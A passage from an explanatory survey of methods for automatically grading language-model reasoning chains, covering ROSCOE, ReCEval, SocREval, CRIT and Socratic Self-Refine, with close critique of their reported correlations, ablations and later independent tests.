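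Copying also scores well. For a DROP question about a Russian campaign of 1695, GPT-3 repeated the passage almost word for word instead of giving an explanation, and the response scored 0.966 for informativeness. But a correct answer to the question about the wrapped tie, "The answer is incorrect, because it was Father's Day", scored only 0.635 for faithfulness.

A smaller group of metrics detects contradictions. These metrics use an entailment model, a classifier that estimates the probabilities that one piece of text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. ROSCOE runs this model on every pair of steps, takes the highest probability of contradiction and subtracts it from 1. A second score does the same for every pairing of a step with a source sentence. Golovneva and colleagues use the highest probability instead of the average because one contradiction is enough to invalidate an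 argument.

This is non-contradiction, the weakest standard of validity. It also misses contradictions that involve three or more statements. Suppose the source states that an intact reactor is safe and that a safe reactor has no graphite outside it. A chain that calls the reactor intact and then mentions graphite outside it contradicts the source. But neither step contradicts any single sentence in the source, and the two steps contradict each other only when combined with the source's rules.

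The model can also miss a plain conflict between two sentences. In one e-SNLI example, the source describes people standing in a line for beer and curry, and the claim is that people are standing in line. GPT-3 rejected the claim because the people were "not just standing in line", yet its reasoning chain scored 0.976 for consistency with the source.

The two remaining groups are simpler. One compares whole texts instead of sentences and flags any step that nearly repeats an earlier one. The other measures fluency with the perplexity of GPT-2, an older language model, and a classifier that estimates whether each step is grammatical.

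### What ReCEval added

Archiki Prasad and colleagues published ReCEval in 2023. It assesses whether each step is correct and whether it contributes something new.

ReCEval also uses entailment models to judge correctness, but it requires each step to be a valid inference from its own contents, the earlier steps and the question. This standard is stricter than ROSCOE's, and a remark such as "the boy was thirsty" should fail it.

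For the second property, ReCEval measures how much a step changes the probability that a language model assigns to the chain's answer. The change is the step's information gain:

gain of step *i* = log₂ P(answer | question, steps 1 to *i*) − log₂ P(answer | question, steps 1 to *i* − 1)

If the answer had a probability of 0.2 before the step and 0.8 after it, the gain is log₂(0.8/0.2) = log₂ 4 = 2 bits. A step that repeats an earlier one should gain about 0 bits. A step that lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.4 has a gain of −1 bit. The gain depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so a step from 0.01 to 0.04 also gains 2 bits, although the answer remains very unlikely. The gains of successive steps add up, and their total depends only on the probabilities before the first step and after the last one.

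The formula uses the chain's own answer, whether or not it is correct. In the water chain that answer is 14. Step 2, which miscounts the water as 10 litres, makes 14 much more likely, so it probably has a large positive gain. Information gain can therefore show that a step helps lead to the chain's answer but not that the step is correct, so ReCEval also needs the correctness test. Utility labels, by contrast, always refer to the correct answer.

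ROSCOE and ReCEval score a reasoning chain without a reference solution for it, but they still need reference solutions beforehand because their models get extra training on collections of human-written reasoning. This is one reason He and colleagues give for trying a general language model instead.

### Tests on artificially damaged chains

Human ratings are expensive, so Golovneva and colleagues also built test data that needed no raters. They took correct solutions from six collections of problems, damaged half of the solutions and checked whether each metric gave the damaged ones lower scores. They used twelve kinds of damage. Some changed the sequence of steps, such as repeating a step, removing one or shuffling them all. Others changed the content by negating a step, replacing a name or inserting a step from an unrelated solution. In mathematics problems, they also replaced or shuffled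 numbers and operations.

On these chains, ROSCOE's best group of metrics had a Somers' D between 0.79 and 1.00, depending on the collection. The best figures for older metrics, which measure things like overlap in wording, were between 0.28 and 0.51.

However, each of these figures is for the kind of damage the metric detected best. The perfect 1.00 comes from metrics that look for repeated steps, tested on EQASC, a set of short explanations made of separate facts. Copying a step there creates two identical sentences, which are easy to find. When the researchers removed a step instead, the same metrics had a Somers' D of −1.00, meaning they scored every damaged chain higher than every intact one. This is probably because a two-step explanation has nothing left to repeat once one step is removed.

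That matters because missing steps are far more common in practice. The annotators found them in 396 of the 965 human-rated chains, more than any other error, and found repetition in only 10. Golovneva and colleagues acknowledge that ROSCOE does not reliably detect missing steps without a reference solution. A model's own gaps may be even harder to find than artificial ones, because deleting a sentence from a finished solution usually leaves a visible jump, while a model that has overlooked a step tends to write an argument that reads smoothly without it.

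The training also resembled the test. The researchers fine-tuned ROSCOE's embedding model on solutions from the same six collections, training it to tell intact chains from ones with the same kinds of damage. On ASDiv, a set of one-step arithmetic problems, fine-tuning raised the best embedding-based score from 0.52 to 0.88. But on the human-rated chains, the alignment metrics did better with an off-the-shelf embedding model on all five tasks, for example by 0.80 to 0.52 on e-SNLI. Training on artificial damage did not help the metrics detect GPT-3's mistakes, and may have made them worse at it.

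Damaged chains are an even poorer test for metrics that use the reference. Every intact chain is identical to its reference, so any mismatch reveals damage. ROUGE-L, an old measure of shared word sequences, has a Somers' D of 1.00 on all six collections even though it does not assess reasoning.

Golovneva and colleagues found that intact and damaged chains usually had well-separated scores within one collection, but that the scores shifted from one collection to the next. Somers' D does not detect this shift because it only compares chains within the same collection. For one metric, a score of about 0.95 separated intact from damaged chains in a set of science explanations. In EQASC, the same threshold would have rejected nearly every chain, including the intact ones. Anyone using the metric as a filter would have to set a new threshold for each kind of problem.

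Artificial errors can expose a grader's weaknesses because the researchers know exactly what they changed. If a grader misses a negated step, for example, the failure is clear. Passing the test shows only that the grader can detect that kind of error in that kind of text.

### Why ROSCOE has two scores on the same chains

On the human-rated chains, ROSCOE's best published correlations with human judgement range from 0.54 to 0.82. Golovneva and colleagues describe most of their correlations as moderate. Each published figure is the highest over all the error types, so even "moderate" overstates how well ROSCOE predicts a person's overall opinion of a chain.

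The detailed results in the paper's appendix show what lies behind each figure:

| Task | Published figure | Error it refers to | Chains with that error | Same metric against overall quality | Best ROSCOE metric against overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.64 | Redundancy | 13 of 200 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| e-SNLI | 0.80 | Hallucination | 4 of 151 | −0.04 | 0.30 |
| DROP | 0.82 | Redundancy | 25 of 210 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
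| Cosmos QA | 0.66 | Redundancy | 15 of 195 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| SemEval | 0.54 | Redundancy | 19 of 209 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

In all five tasks, a metric that looks for repeated steps has the highest figure. It is good at spotting padded chains, but on four of the tasks it barely predicts whether an expert thought the chain was good. On DROP, its Somers' D of 0.04 means it would pick the better of two chains about 52% of the time.

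He et al. report 0.32 for ROSCOE on GSM8K, while the original paper reports 0.64. Both figures are correct and come from the same metric applied to the same 200 chains. They differ because He et al. measured agreement with overall quality ratings, while the original paper measured detection of one rare fault.

The older metrics in the original comparison need similar care. On DROP, the published figure for BARTScore, which measures how probable one text is given another, is −0.835. The figure is negative because BARTScore gave higher scores to redundant chains. With its scores reversed, BARTScore would have detected redundancy slightly better than ROSCOE's best metric, so the claim that ROSCOE outperforms the baselines depends here on the direction of the baseline's scores.

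### Picking the best metric afterwards

Each figure in the table's last column comes from the ROSCOE metric that best predicted expert judgement on that task, and that metric was different each time. It was a repetition score on GSM8K, informativeness on e-SNLI, the contradiction test against the source on Cosmos QA, and the grammar classifier on DROP. Someone with a new set of reasoning chains would therefore not know in advance which metric to use.

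He and colleagues say that they report the best result for each group of metrics. Taking the best metric for each of the four released tasks gives ROSCOE an average of 0.26. But the highest average for a single metric used on all four tasks is 0.13 in Golovneva and colleagues' tables, for one version of informativeness. So about half of ROSCOE's apparent agreement with overall quality comes from choosing the metric for each task after seeing the results.

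Luck accounts for some of this. The appendix lists 23 reference-free scores per task, counting versions with different embedding models. If all 23 were unrelated to quality and to one another, the best would still reach a Somers' D of about 0.1 on 200 chains by chance. Chance can produce much higher values when errors are rare. With only four hallucinations among the 151 e-SNLI chains, the best of 23 useless metrics would typically score above 0.5. Golovneva and colleagues leave out correlations that are not statistically significant, but they test each one separately. With 23 scores and up to nine error types, there are around 200 chances per task for a high correlation to appear by luck. The 0.80 on e-SNLI could well be such a case.

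The ROSCOE paper discusses an extreme case in which one of its contradiction scores has a correlation of 0.98 with repetition on GSM8K. Only two chains in that set contain repetition, and both happened to score low.

The usual remedy is to choose the metric on one set of chains and report its result on another. The ROSCOE data has so few examples of most errors that splitting them would leave very little to test on, but it has enough overall quality ratings to split. Committing to a single metric before looking at the ratings would also work.

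Reporting only the best of many results favours the older metrics in a comparison with a prompted grader. That makes the prompted grader's wins more convincing and its losses less so. On e-SNLI, for instance, GPT-4 with the simple prompt had a Somers' D of 0.24, below ROSCOE's 0.30, but the 0.30 is the best of 23 results, so the gap is weak evidence that ROSCOE is better.

ReCEval's result on GSM8K has the same problem. Its best metric reached 0.36 against overall quality, and ROSCOE's best reached 0.32. This gap is too small to show that ReCEval is better, because each figure was chosen as the highest in its group and the test used 200 chains. Prasad and colleagues did not test ReCEval on the other three tasks.

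Giving the metrics a human-written solution to compare with makes a much larger difference. On GSM8K, ROSCOE's best correlation with overall quality rises from 0.32 to 0.81 with the reference, and even ROUGE-L reaches 0.59. For e-SNLI, the only other released task with human-written explanations, the gain is smaller, from 0.30 to 0.43. This may be because good solutions to an arithmetic problem usually share their numbers, while good explanations of why one sentence follows from another may share few words.

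SocREval's scores had a correlation of 0.82 with human ratings on GSM8K when He and colleagues ran it with GPT-4 and no reference. ROSCOE's correlation was 0.32 without a reference and 0.81 with one. The 0.64 in the original ROSCOE paper is not comparable, because it measures how well a metric found 13 padded solutions.

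## SocREval: three Socratic strategies in one grading prompt

SocREval is a prompt that gets GPT-4 to score a whole reasoning chain without training or a human-written solution. He and colleagues added three instructions to a plain grading prompt. The instructions are based on the Socratic method, in which a teacher draws out a pupil's thinking with probing questions. He and colleagues chose definition, maieutics and dialectic from a list of ten strategies by Edward Chang, who had already applied the method to prompts. Their paper appeared online in 2023 and at a conference in 2024.

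### How the prompt works

The prompt starts with an instruction and one graded chain as a demonstration, followed by the new question and chain and a reminder of the instruction. The plain version asks GPT-4 the same question about overall quality that the ROSCOE annotators answered, with the same scale from 1 to 5. It describes only the two ends of the scale and doesn't define the difference between, for example, a 2 and a 3.

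Each task's demonstration is the first reasoning chain in that task's collection. The GSM8K demonstration is a flawless solution to a problem about a woman who sells her ducks' eggs, and it has a score of 5. The Cosmos QA demonstration has a score of 3 because it reaches the right answer through an assumption that the passage doesn't support. The demonstration also shows GPT-4 how to format its reply so that a program can read the score.

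The Definition strategy adds one sentence to the plain prompt, instructing GPT-4 to consider both the explanation and the answer. Socrates used definitions to clarify what a word meant, and the added sentence does this for "quality".

Maieutics is the Socratic practice of helping people bring out what they already know. SocREval applies it by having GPT-4 write a short analysis of the reasoning chain before giving a score.

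Dialectic means examining a matter from several points of view. SocREval applies it by having GPT-4 answer the question itself, then score the reasoning chain in light of that answer.

The full prompt combines all three strategies. GPT-4 solves the problem, writes an analysis comparing the chain with its own solution, and then scores the chain, so that it can base the score on the solution and the analysis. Adding dialectic also adds a model solution to the demonstration, and adding maieutics adds a written analysis, so GPT-4 has an example of how to carry out each of these strategies.

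SocREval leaves out elenchus, or cross-examination, which tests a claim by asking for the evidence behind it. He et al. considered it unnecessary because the question and passage already contain what a grader needs. They add that it could matter for tasks such as StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions depend on outside facts. Their reasoning fits GSM8K better than Cosmos QA, where a grader often has to judge assumptions about everyday life that the passage doesn't state.

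### Results on the four tasks

Hangfeng He and colleagues used gpt-4-0613, a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, to grade the four released sets of ROSCOE chains. The table gives Somers' D between each grader's scores and the experts' ratings of overall quality.

| Grader | GSM8K | e-SNLI | DROP | Cosmos QA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSCOE with a reference | 0.81 | 0.43 | – | – | – |
| ROSCOE without a reference | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
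| ReCEval | 0.36 | – | – | – | – |
| Plain GPT-4 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Definition | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Maieutics | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Dialectic | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Definition + maieutics | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Definition + dialectic | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Maieutics + dialectic | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
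| Full SocREval | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

The three strategies together raise the average from 0.40 to 0.58 and the GSM8K figure from 0.57 to 0.82. If the experts preferred one of two GSM8K chains, the plain prompt would pick the same one about 79% of the time and full SocREval about 91%, with ties broken at random. Most of the improvement in the average comes from GSM8K and e-SNLI. DROP gains 0.07 and Cosmos QA only 0.03.

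The rows with two strategies come from He and colleagues' ablation study, in which they removed one strategy at a time from the full prompt. On GSM8K, dialectic matters most. No prompt without it scores above 0.64, while dialectic and the one-sentence definition together reach 0.81. On e-SNLI, maieutics alone matches the full prompt at 0.58, and no prompt without it scores above 0.38. He and colleagues write that removing any strategy makes the grader worse, which is true on average but not on every task. On Cosmos QA, for example, the grader does slightly better without dialectic.

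Some of the smaller differences between prompts are probably noise. On e-SNLI, adding either definition or dialectic to maieutics lowers the correlation, but adding both brings it back to 0.58, which is hard to explain except by chance. He and colleagues report that every GPT-4 correlation in the table is highly significant, but this shows only that each correlation differs from zero, not that one prompt is better than another.

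He and colleagues also tested whether the exact wording matters. They tried five paraphrases of the full prompt and, separately, five other demonstrations for each task. Both times the average was 0.57 with a standard deviation of 0.01. Single tasks varied more, by up to 0.04 on e-SNLI and 0.03 on Cosmos QA, so the gain on Cosmos QA is no larger than the effect of rewording the prompt. They conclude that the wording matters little as long as the prompt contains the strategies. Their results support this for SocREval, but they did not paraphrase the plain prompt, and a better-worded version might have narrowed the gap.

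Full SocREval cost less than 2.1 times as much as the plain prompt at the prices of the time. The plain prompt produces a single number and SocREval produces a couple of paragraphs, but much of the cost of each comes from reading the demonstration, the question and the chain. He et al. compare this increase with that of self-consistency, which samples many answers and takes the most common one, and can multiply costs by 40.

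### Plain GPT-4 is too lenient

With the plain prompt, GPT-4 scored GSM8K chains with correct answers much as the experts did but overrated those with wrong answers. It gave the water chain a 4, while the experts gave it a 2. In another problem, a man has $42 for the week and spends $7 on a ticket and $7 on popcorn each time he goes to the cinema. The chain included the price of popcorn only twice and put the rest of the money toward tickets, which gave four visits instead of the correct three. With the same prompt, GPT-4 gave this chain full marks, while the experts gave it a 2.

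One likely reason is that the plain prompt makes GPT-4 give a number straight away, without working anything out first. A wrong solution can look much like a right one if every calculation in it is correct. With maieutics, GPT-4 lowered its score for the water chain to 2, matching the experts. Its written analysis began by praising the "clear and logical breakdown" but then found the actual mistake, which was that the chain should have doubled the amount because each girl got 4 litres.

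Leniency is still a problem for prompted graders. *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) tested language models as direct judges of clinical reasoning, using real urology cases in which physicians had labelled each step. Specificity, the share of faulty reasoning that a judge rejects, ranged from 0.04 to 0.41, so the worst judge accepted about 96% of the faulty reasoning.

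### What the average hides

SocREval's scores match the experts' exactly only slightly more often than plain GPT-4's do, 52% of the time compared with 48%, although the average distance from the experts' scores falls from 0.91 points to 0.68. Agreement rises more, from 69% to 80%, when the scale has just two levels, 5 and anything lower. SocREval is clearly better than plain GPT-4 at telling a flawless chain from a flawed one, but it remains poor at judging how bad a flawed one is. It is therefore more useful for filtering out imperfect solutions than for deciding whether a solution deserves a 2 or a 4.

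He and colleagues also compared SocREval's overall scores with the experts' labels for particular errors. Averaged over the four tasks, SocREval does much better than reference-free ROSCOE on missing steps, with a Somers' D of 0.52 against 0.33, and on incoherence, with 0.51 against 0.31. It does worse than ROSCOE on hallucination (0.43 against 0.54), redundancy (0.34 against 0.69) and grammar (−0.03 against 0.44). Plain GPT-4 also does slightly better than SocREval on hallucination, at 0.47.

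The comparison favours ROSCOE, which could use a different metric for each error and each task, while SocREval had one score for everything. These three errors were also almost uncorrelated with the experts' own overall ratings (0.04 for hallucination, 0.10 for redundancy and −0.01 for grammar), so a grader that imitates the experts well should not track these errors closely. Even so, SocREval is the wrong tool for finding padded or ungrammatical chains. He and colleagues suggest asking the model directly about each type of error, but they did not try this.

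### Four graded chains

Examples from He and colleagues show how the strategies can go wrong. In one GSM8K problem, Mike scores 4 points in the first half of a ping-pong session and 25% more in the second. The chain calculates 4 × 1.25 = 5, adds 4 + 5 = 9 and answers 9. This is correct, and both the experts and plain GPT-4 gave it 5. With maieutics, GPT-4 wrote that the chain put the second half at "5 points while it should be 5 points" and lowered the score to 2. It seems to have begun generating a criticism before checking for an error, then scored the chain as if the criticism made sense.

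Dialectic did even worse on the same chain. GPT-4 correctly arrived at 9 by the same two calculations but gave the chain a 1. This version of the prompt has no written analysis, so the score is unexplained.

The full prompt can also produce scores that are too high. In one problem, a football team played 22 games and won 8 more than it lost, and the chain's final answer was 7 wins. GPT-4 correctly found 15 wins and 7 losses, and noted that the chain had confused the two. It still gave the chain a 3, apparently as credit for setting up the right equation. The experts gave it a 1, as did plain GPT-4 and GPT-4 with each strategy alone.

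He and colleagues present one word problem as a success for SocREval. Blake runs 15 round trips over the full length of a 100-yard field, while Kelly runs one, followed by 34 shorter round trips to the 40-yard line. Blake therefore covers 15 × 200 = 3,000 yards, 80 more than Kelly's 200 + 34 × 80 = 2,920. The reasoning chain left out the return trips and Kelly's first run, and gave the answer as 140. Plain GPT-4 scored the chain 5, while full SocREval scored it 2, the same as the experts.

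But GPT-4's own solution was also wrong, because it left out Kelly's first run and got a difference of 280 yards. It then judged the chain's distance for Kelly correct, although the chain had 1,360 yards and GPT-4 had just calculated 2,720. Its score matched the experts' only because the chain's answer, 140, differed from its own incorrect answer. With dialectic alone, GPT-4 made an arithmetic error, reached the same incorrect answer as the chain and gave the chain a score of 4.

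The examples show that a score can agree with the experts' even when the criticism behind it is mistaken, which matters to anyone who wants to use the written analysis as feedback. Because the examples are few and were hand-picked, they cannot show how often this happens.

### Is the gain Socratic?

SocREval is named for the source of its ideas, but it has little in common with a Socratic dialogue. GPT-4 receives one prompt and writes one reply. There are no follow-up questions, and the model that wrote the reasoning chain is not asked to defend it. SocREval also leaves out elenchus, the strategy closest to what Socrates does in Plato's dialogues, and its prompts never mention Socrates. The experiments can show which instructions help, but not whether their Socratic origin matters.

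He and colleagues acknowledge that maieutics is similar to chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model reasons before it answers. This does not always improve grading. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024) tested chain-of-thought prompting on the same version of GPT-4, using 160 solutions by GPT-3.5, half of them correct. GPT-4 judged 78.75% of them correctly when it answered yes or no at once and 79.375% when it reasoned first, a difference of one solution. Maieutics also helped only modestly on GSM8K, and not at all on Cosmos QA.

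The large effect of maieutics on e-SNLI may have another cause. The demonstration for that task has the correct answer but begins with an irrelevant guess about why two women are embracing, and it gets a 4. The plain prompt gives only this score, while the maieutics prompt also includes an analysis explaining why the guess counts against the response, which gives GPT-4 some information about the marking standard. Consistent with this, maieutics raised the correlation with the error labels for redundancy from 0.07 to 0.35, and for missing steps from −0.04 to 0.45. The effect can't depend on that one analysis, since SocREval did nearly as well with five other demonstrations. But He and colleagues did not test a prompt that included the analysis in the demonstration without asking GPT-4 to write its own, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

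Dialectic gives the grader a reference solution, which GPT-4 writes itself. He and colleagues compare it to the "pseudo references" that other researchers had used to evaluate summaries. On GSM8K, a human-written reference had greatly improved ROSCOE, and GPT-4 with the definition sentence rises from 0.62 to 0.81 when it writes its own reference. On the other tasks, the answer is only yes or no, so a reference helps less in judging the quality of an explanation, and dialectic alone adds between 0.01 and 0.07.

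On GSM8K, SocREval may therefore mostly check the answer, which would be enough there for fairly good agreement with the experts. Measuring agreement separately among chains with correct answers and among chains with wrong ones would test this. He and colleagues plot the scores of the two groups but don't report correlations within them.

A teacher who marks homework without an answer key also solves the problem first, but is still judging the student's working. SocREval removes the need for human-written solutions, whatever its method is called. The maieutics strategy found the real mistake in the water chain without a separate solution to compare it with. The data from He and colleagues also support their main claim that these instructions bring GPT-4 closer to the experts and that the exact wording matters little, whereas earlier work on Socratic prompts had relied mostly on individual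 examples.

Because SocREval depends on GPT-4's own solution, it is reliable only on problems GPT-4 can solve, and those are the problems for which people least need a grader. This dependence also makes contamination a more serious concern. He and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 may have seen the test problems in training. They argue that this would have left the Socratic prompt less room to improve on the plain one, and expect SocREval to do well on new data. But if GPT-4 had memorised the answers, the Socratic prompt's instruction to solve the problem first would help it recall them. The paper also leaves open whether GPT-4 can grade its own reasoning chains, which would be more likely to share mistakes with its reference solution.

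### Later tests by other researchers

*LLM Reasoners* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tests SocREval on six tasks, including GSM8K and Cosmos QA. People had labelled each reasoning chain as correct or incorrect, and the researchers measured how often a grader agreed with those labels. They also tested answer matching, which accepts a chain if its answer matches the stored one.

| Task | Faulty chains | Answer matching | SocREval | SocREval on faulty chains | SocREval on sound chains |
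|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 50% | 94% | 89% | 89% | 89% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 79% | 94% | 85% | 92% | 55% |
| StrategyQA | 65% | 76% | 71% | 96% | 24% |
| Cosmos QA | 83% | 67% | 80% | 91% | 29% |
| Logical deduction | 98% | 87% | 89% | 89% | 100% |
| Word sorting | 89% | 94% | 77% | 76% | 85% |

SocREval agrees with the human verdict 82% of the time on average. Answer matching, which compares the answer with a stored one, averages 85%, and it also does better on GSM8K, SocREval's best task in the original study. Both averages need some caution because most of the chains are faulty. A grader that rejected every chain would average 77% and would beat SocREval on Cosmos QA, logical deduction and word sorting.

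The last column is more worrying. On StrategyQA and Cosmos QA, SocREval rejected more than 70% of the sound chains, so it was far too strict on tasks where the expected problem was leniency. (One sentence in the paper's appendix attributes the drop to the faulty chains, but the tables and main text show it in the sound ones.) Hao and colleagues blame GPT-4's own solutions, because when GPT-4 gets a problem wrong, it marks down a chain that got it right. This cannot be the whole explanation. StrategyQA's questions have yes-or-no answers, so even guesses would agree with a sound chain about half the time, but SocREval accepted only 24% of them. The conversion of a five-point score into a verdict may also contribute. If only a 5 counts as correct, any small complaint gets a sound chain rejected.

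This study also includes the closest thing to a comparison with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. One grader reasoned in writing about each step before judging it, with no Socratic instructions, and averaged 81%. It had three demonstrations where SocREval had one, and it cost 43 cents per word-sorting problem, compared with 3 cents for SocREval. A grader that judged the whole chain without reasoning first averaged only 56%, mainly because it approved most of the faulty chains in arithmetic, logical deduction and word sorting. Written reasoning therefore clearly helped on those tasks, even without Socratic instructions.

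Hao and colleagues' own grader, AutoRace, averaged 86% without solving the problem first. It follows a checklist that GPT-4 writes for each task by comparing four faulty solutions with correct ones.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Correctness*, tested SocREval on reasoning about code. Their four datasets cover writing functions, fixing reported problems in software projects, summarising code and detecting bugs. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o generated the reasoning chains, and experts labelled each one as correct or incorrect. SocREval's Somers' D was between 0.14 and 0.18, meaning it scored a correct chain above an incorrect one only 57% to 59% of the time, counting ties as half. These figures are not directly comparable with the 0.58 for the ROSCOE ratings, which are a different kind of label. However, SocREval was barely better than chance on these tasks, contrary to what He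 and colleagues expected for new data.

A plain grading prompt did worse still, with values from −0.01 to 0.09. However, Li and colleagues ran it on GPT-4o-mini and SocREval on GPT-4 or GPT-4.1, so the gap could come from the model as much as from the prompt. Their own grader, VERA, also used GPT-4o-mini and reached 0.28 to 0.44. It can search the web to check technical claims, and it penalises overconfident reasoning about vague tasks. VERA does not write its own solution before grading, yet even without web search it did better than SocREval on three of the four sets.

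Li and colleagues call the weakness of dialectic "self-generated reference bias". In one clear case, a programmer has to write a function that lists the "silenced" arguments of a command, but the task does not explain what "silenced" means. The chain treated any argument with the value False as silenced. GPT-4's own solution did the same, and SocREval gave the chain 5 out of 5, although the experts had marked it as incorrect. Of all the misjudgements that Li and colleagues put in this category, 97.3% were approvals of faulty reasoning, partly because the category is defined as cases in which the grader mistakes a shared error for correctness.

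In Hao and colleagues' tests, SocREval rejected good chains, and on code it mostly approved bad ones. Both errors can occur when the reference the model wrote for itself is wrong. The model may then reject a sound chain that disagrees with the reference, or approve a faulty chain that makes the same mistake.

Nobody appears to have repeated the original four-task test with a model from 2025 or 2026, so the correlations of 0.58 and 0.82 come from a 2023 model grading chains from the older GPT-3. A current model would solve nearly every GSM8K problem, so its reference solutions there should seldom be wrong. Many current models also reason before they reply, so maieutics may add little. It is unknown how well SocREval would work on problems that such a model cannot solve.

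## Graders that question one claim at a time

SocREval leaves out elenchus, the part of the Socratic method in which Socrates cross-examines a claim. In Plato's *Laches*, a general defines courage as endurance. Socrates gets him to agree that courage is always admirable and that foolish endurance is not. These three beliefs are inconsistent, so the general has to give one up. Elenchus tests only whether a claim is consistent with the speaker's other beliefs, so a claim that passes can still be false.

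Someone could question the water chain in the same way, by asking how many girls there are (two), how much each got (4 litres), how much they got between them (8 litres), and how much that makes with the boy's 6 (14 litres). Each question is easy, and the last answer reveals the mistake because step 2 gave 10 litres.

A model can make the same discovery with a single grading prompt. But in He and colleagues' method everything comes in one reply, and the score may not reflect the rest of that reply, as happened in the football problem. With separate questions, the model has to judge one claim at a time, and its answers can count directly towards the grade.

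### How CRIT cross-examines a document

Chang (2023), in *Prompting Large Language Models With the Socratic Method*, describes a set of grading prompts called CRIT, the Critical Reading Inquisitive Template. He designed it for research papers, opinion pieces and news articles and ran it on GPT-3. It works as follows:

1. The model finds the document's conclusion. The prompt suggests looking near phrases such as "in summary" or "therefore".
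2. The model lists the reasons given for the conclusion.
3. For each reason, the model states the evidence and classifies it as a theory, an opinion, statistics or a claim from another source. It then rates the argument's validity and the source's credibility from 1 to 10.
4. If the evidence is a claim from another source, CRIT starts again on that source and uses the resulting scores.
5. The model looks for counter-arguments and rates them in the same way.
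6. A formula combines all the ratings.

Two more prompts, meant mainly for students, have the model justify its ratings and consider whether the argument would hold in another time or place. "Validity" here means how strongly a reason supports the conclusion. It is a matter of degree, unlike in a proof, where a step either follows or doesn't.

The formula multiplies the two ratings for each reason and counter-reason, then takes the average. Suppose a letter to a newspaper argues that a town should close its high street to cars. One reason is that injuries fell after a neighbouring town did so, and the model rates this 8 for validity and 9 for credibility. The other is the writer's impression that most shoppers come on foot, which gets 6 and 5. The model then suggests a counter-reason, that deliveries would become harder, and gives it 5 and 8. With the ratings as fractions of 10, the score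 is:

(0.8 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) / 3 = (0.72 + 0.30 + 0.40) / 3 ≈ 0.47

This formula gives counter-reasons a plus sign, so a stronger objection raises the score. If the point about deliveries had earned 10 and 10, the letter would have scored 0.67. Subtracting the counter-reason would fix this and lower the original score to 0.21. Chang calls the calculation a weighted sum, so he may have intended a negative weight for counter-reasons, but the formula he prints has none.

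Chang's own worked example avoids the problem by leaving out the counter-argument. The example is a textbook paragraph arguing for regulating advertising aimed at children. GPT-3 found three reasons and scored them 8 and 8, 9 and 9, and 9 and 9. It scored a counter-argument 6 and 6. Chang reports a final score of 75%, which is the average for the three reasons alone. His formula would have given about 66%.

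The ratings are also doubtful. The two numbers are the same every time, and GPT-3 rated the credibility of the sources at 8 or 9 although the paragraph cites none. It was probably giving one general impression twice. The counter-argument, "Difficult to put information regulation in practice", is an objection to the conclusion, not to the reason it was supposed to attack, which was that advertisers blur the line between programmes and adverts.

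Chang supports CRIT with case analyses based on textbook exercises, but does not report how well its scores correlate with human ratings. His pilot study compared sending the prompts one by one with sending them all together. The results were similar on short texts. On long articles, separate prompts produced clearer and better organised reports, but both versions scored about the same on multiple-choice questions. His evidence for separate prompts therefore concerns presentation more than accuracy, and he left larger tests for later.

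### Debates, diagnoses and audit records

*SocraSynth* (Chang, 2024) uses CRIT to judge debates between language models. Two copies of GPT-4 debated whether to regulate the use of language models in academic research, with Agent A in favour and Agent B against. Three models then scored both sides on five topics. They scored the debate a second time with the roles of argument and counter-argument swapped, to check that the order of presentation didn't determine the result.

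| Judge | A argues, B counters | B argues, A counters |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | A wins 37–32 | 38–38 |
| GPT-3.5 | A wins 36–33 | A wins 39–36 |
| GPT-4 | A wins 39–32 | A wins 38–33 |

One of the six results is a tie, although Chang writes that A won with all three judges both before and after the roles were swapped, and that this supports CRIT. For the judge that gave the tie, swapping the roles removed a five-point lead. All three judges are OpenAI models, and one of them wrote both sides of the debate, so their agreement is weak evidence that A argued better. The experiment also has no human verdict to compare with theirs.

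The next system, EVINCE, has models debate a medical diagnosis and then combines their predictions, giving more weight to models with higher CRIT scores. Chang (2024), in *Ensuring Diagnosis Accuracy in Healthcare AI with the EVINCE framework*, tested it on 304 sets of symptoms. GPT-4 scored 82.8% on its own and 87.5% after a debate with Claude 3, with partial credit when the recorded disease was its second or third guess. The gain is useful, but the test measured diagnosis rather than grading, and comparing models before and after a debate can't separate CRIT's contribution from the effect of the debate itself. In the one case where Chang describes the final weighting in detail, all the models had equal scores and a simple average was enough.

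*TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) is a format for recording what an AI system claimed, on what evidence, which objections it considered and what verdict followed. (A metric based on Stephen Toulmin's model of argument has the same name.) It uses CRIT's questions, but each claim ends up accepted, accepted with qualification, revised, deferred or rejected. Its scores measure compliance with a declared set of rules. Chang and Chang hold that no single number can objectively measure the quality of reasoning, a departure from CRIT's score of 75%.

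They describe their main example, a plan for a flood rescue, as an illustration and leave the evaluation to future work. One planned test would compare the step-by-step procedure with a single call to a model, a comparison that CRIT has lacked since 2023. So none of these three projects has reported a correlation with human ratings.

### Answering each sub-question again

CRIT relies on the model's opinion of each claim. A model can instead try to work out the claim for itself, several times, to see whether it gets the same result. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SSR*, built their Socratic Self-Refine method on this idea. (Socratic-PRMBench, despite its name, is a test set for process reward models.)

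The method starts by having a model split a finished solution into pairs of sub-questions and sub-answers. For the water chain, these might be "How much did each girl get?" (4), "How much did the children take altogether?" (10) and "How much is left?" (14). The model then answers each sub-question several times from scratch, given the original problem and all the earlier pairs. The confidence in a step is the share of new answers that match the old one:

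confidence in step *t* = number of matching new answers / number of new answers

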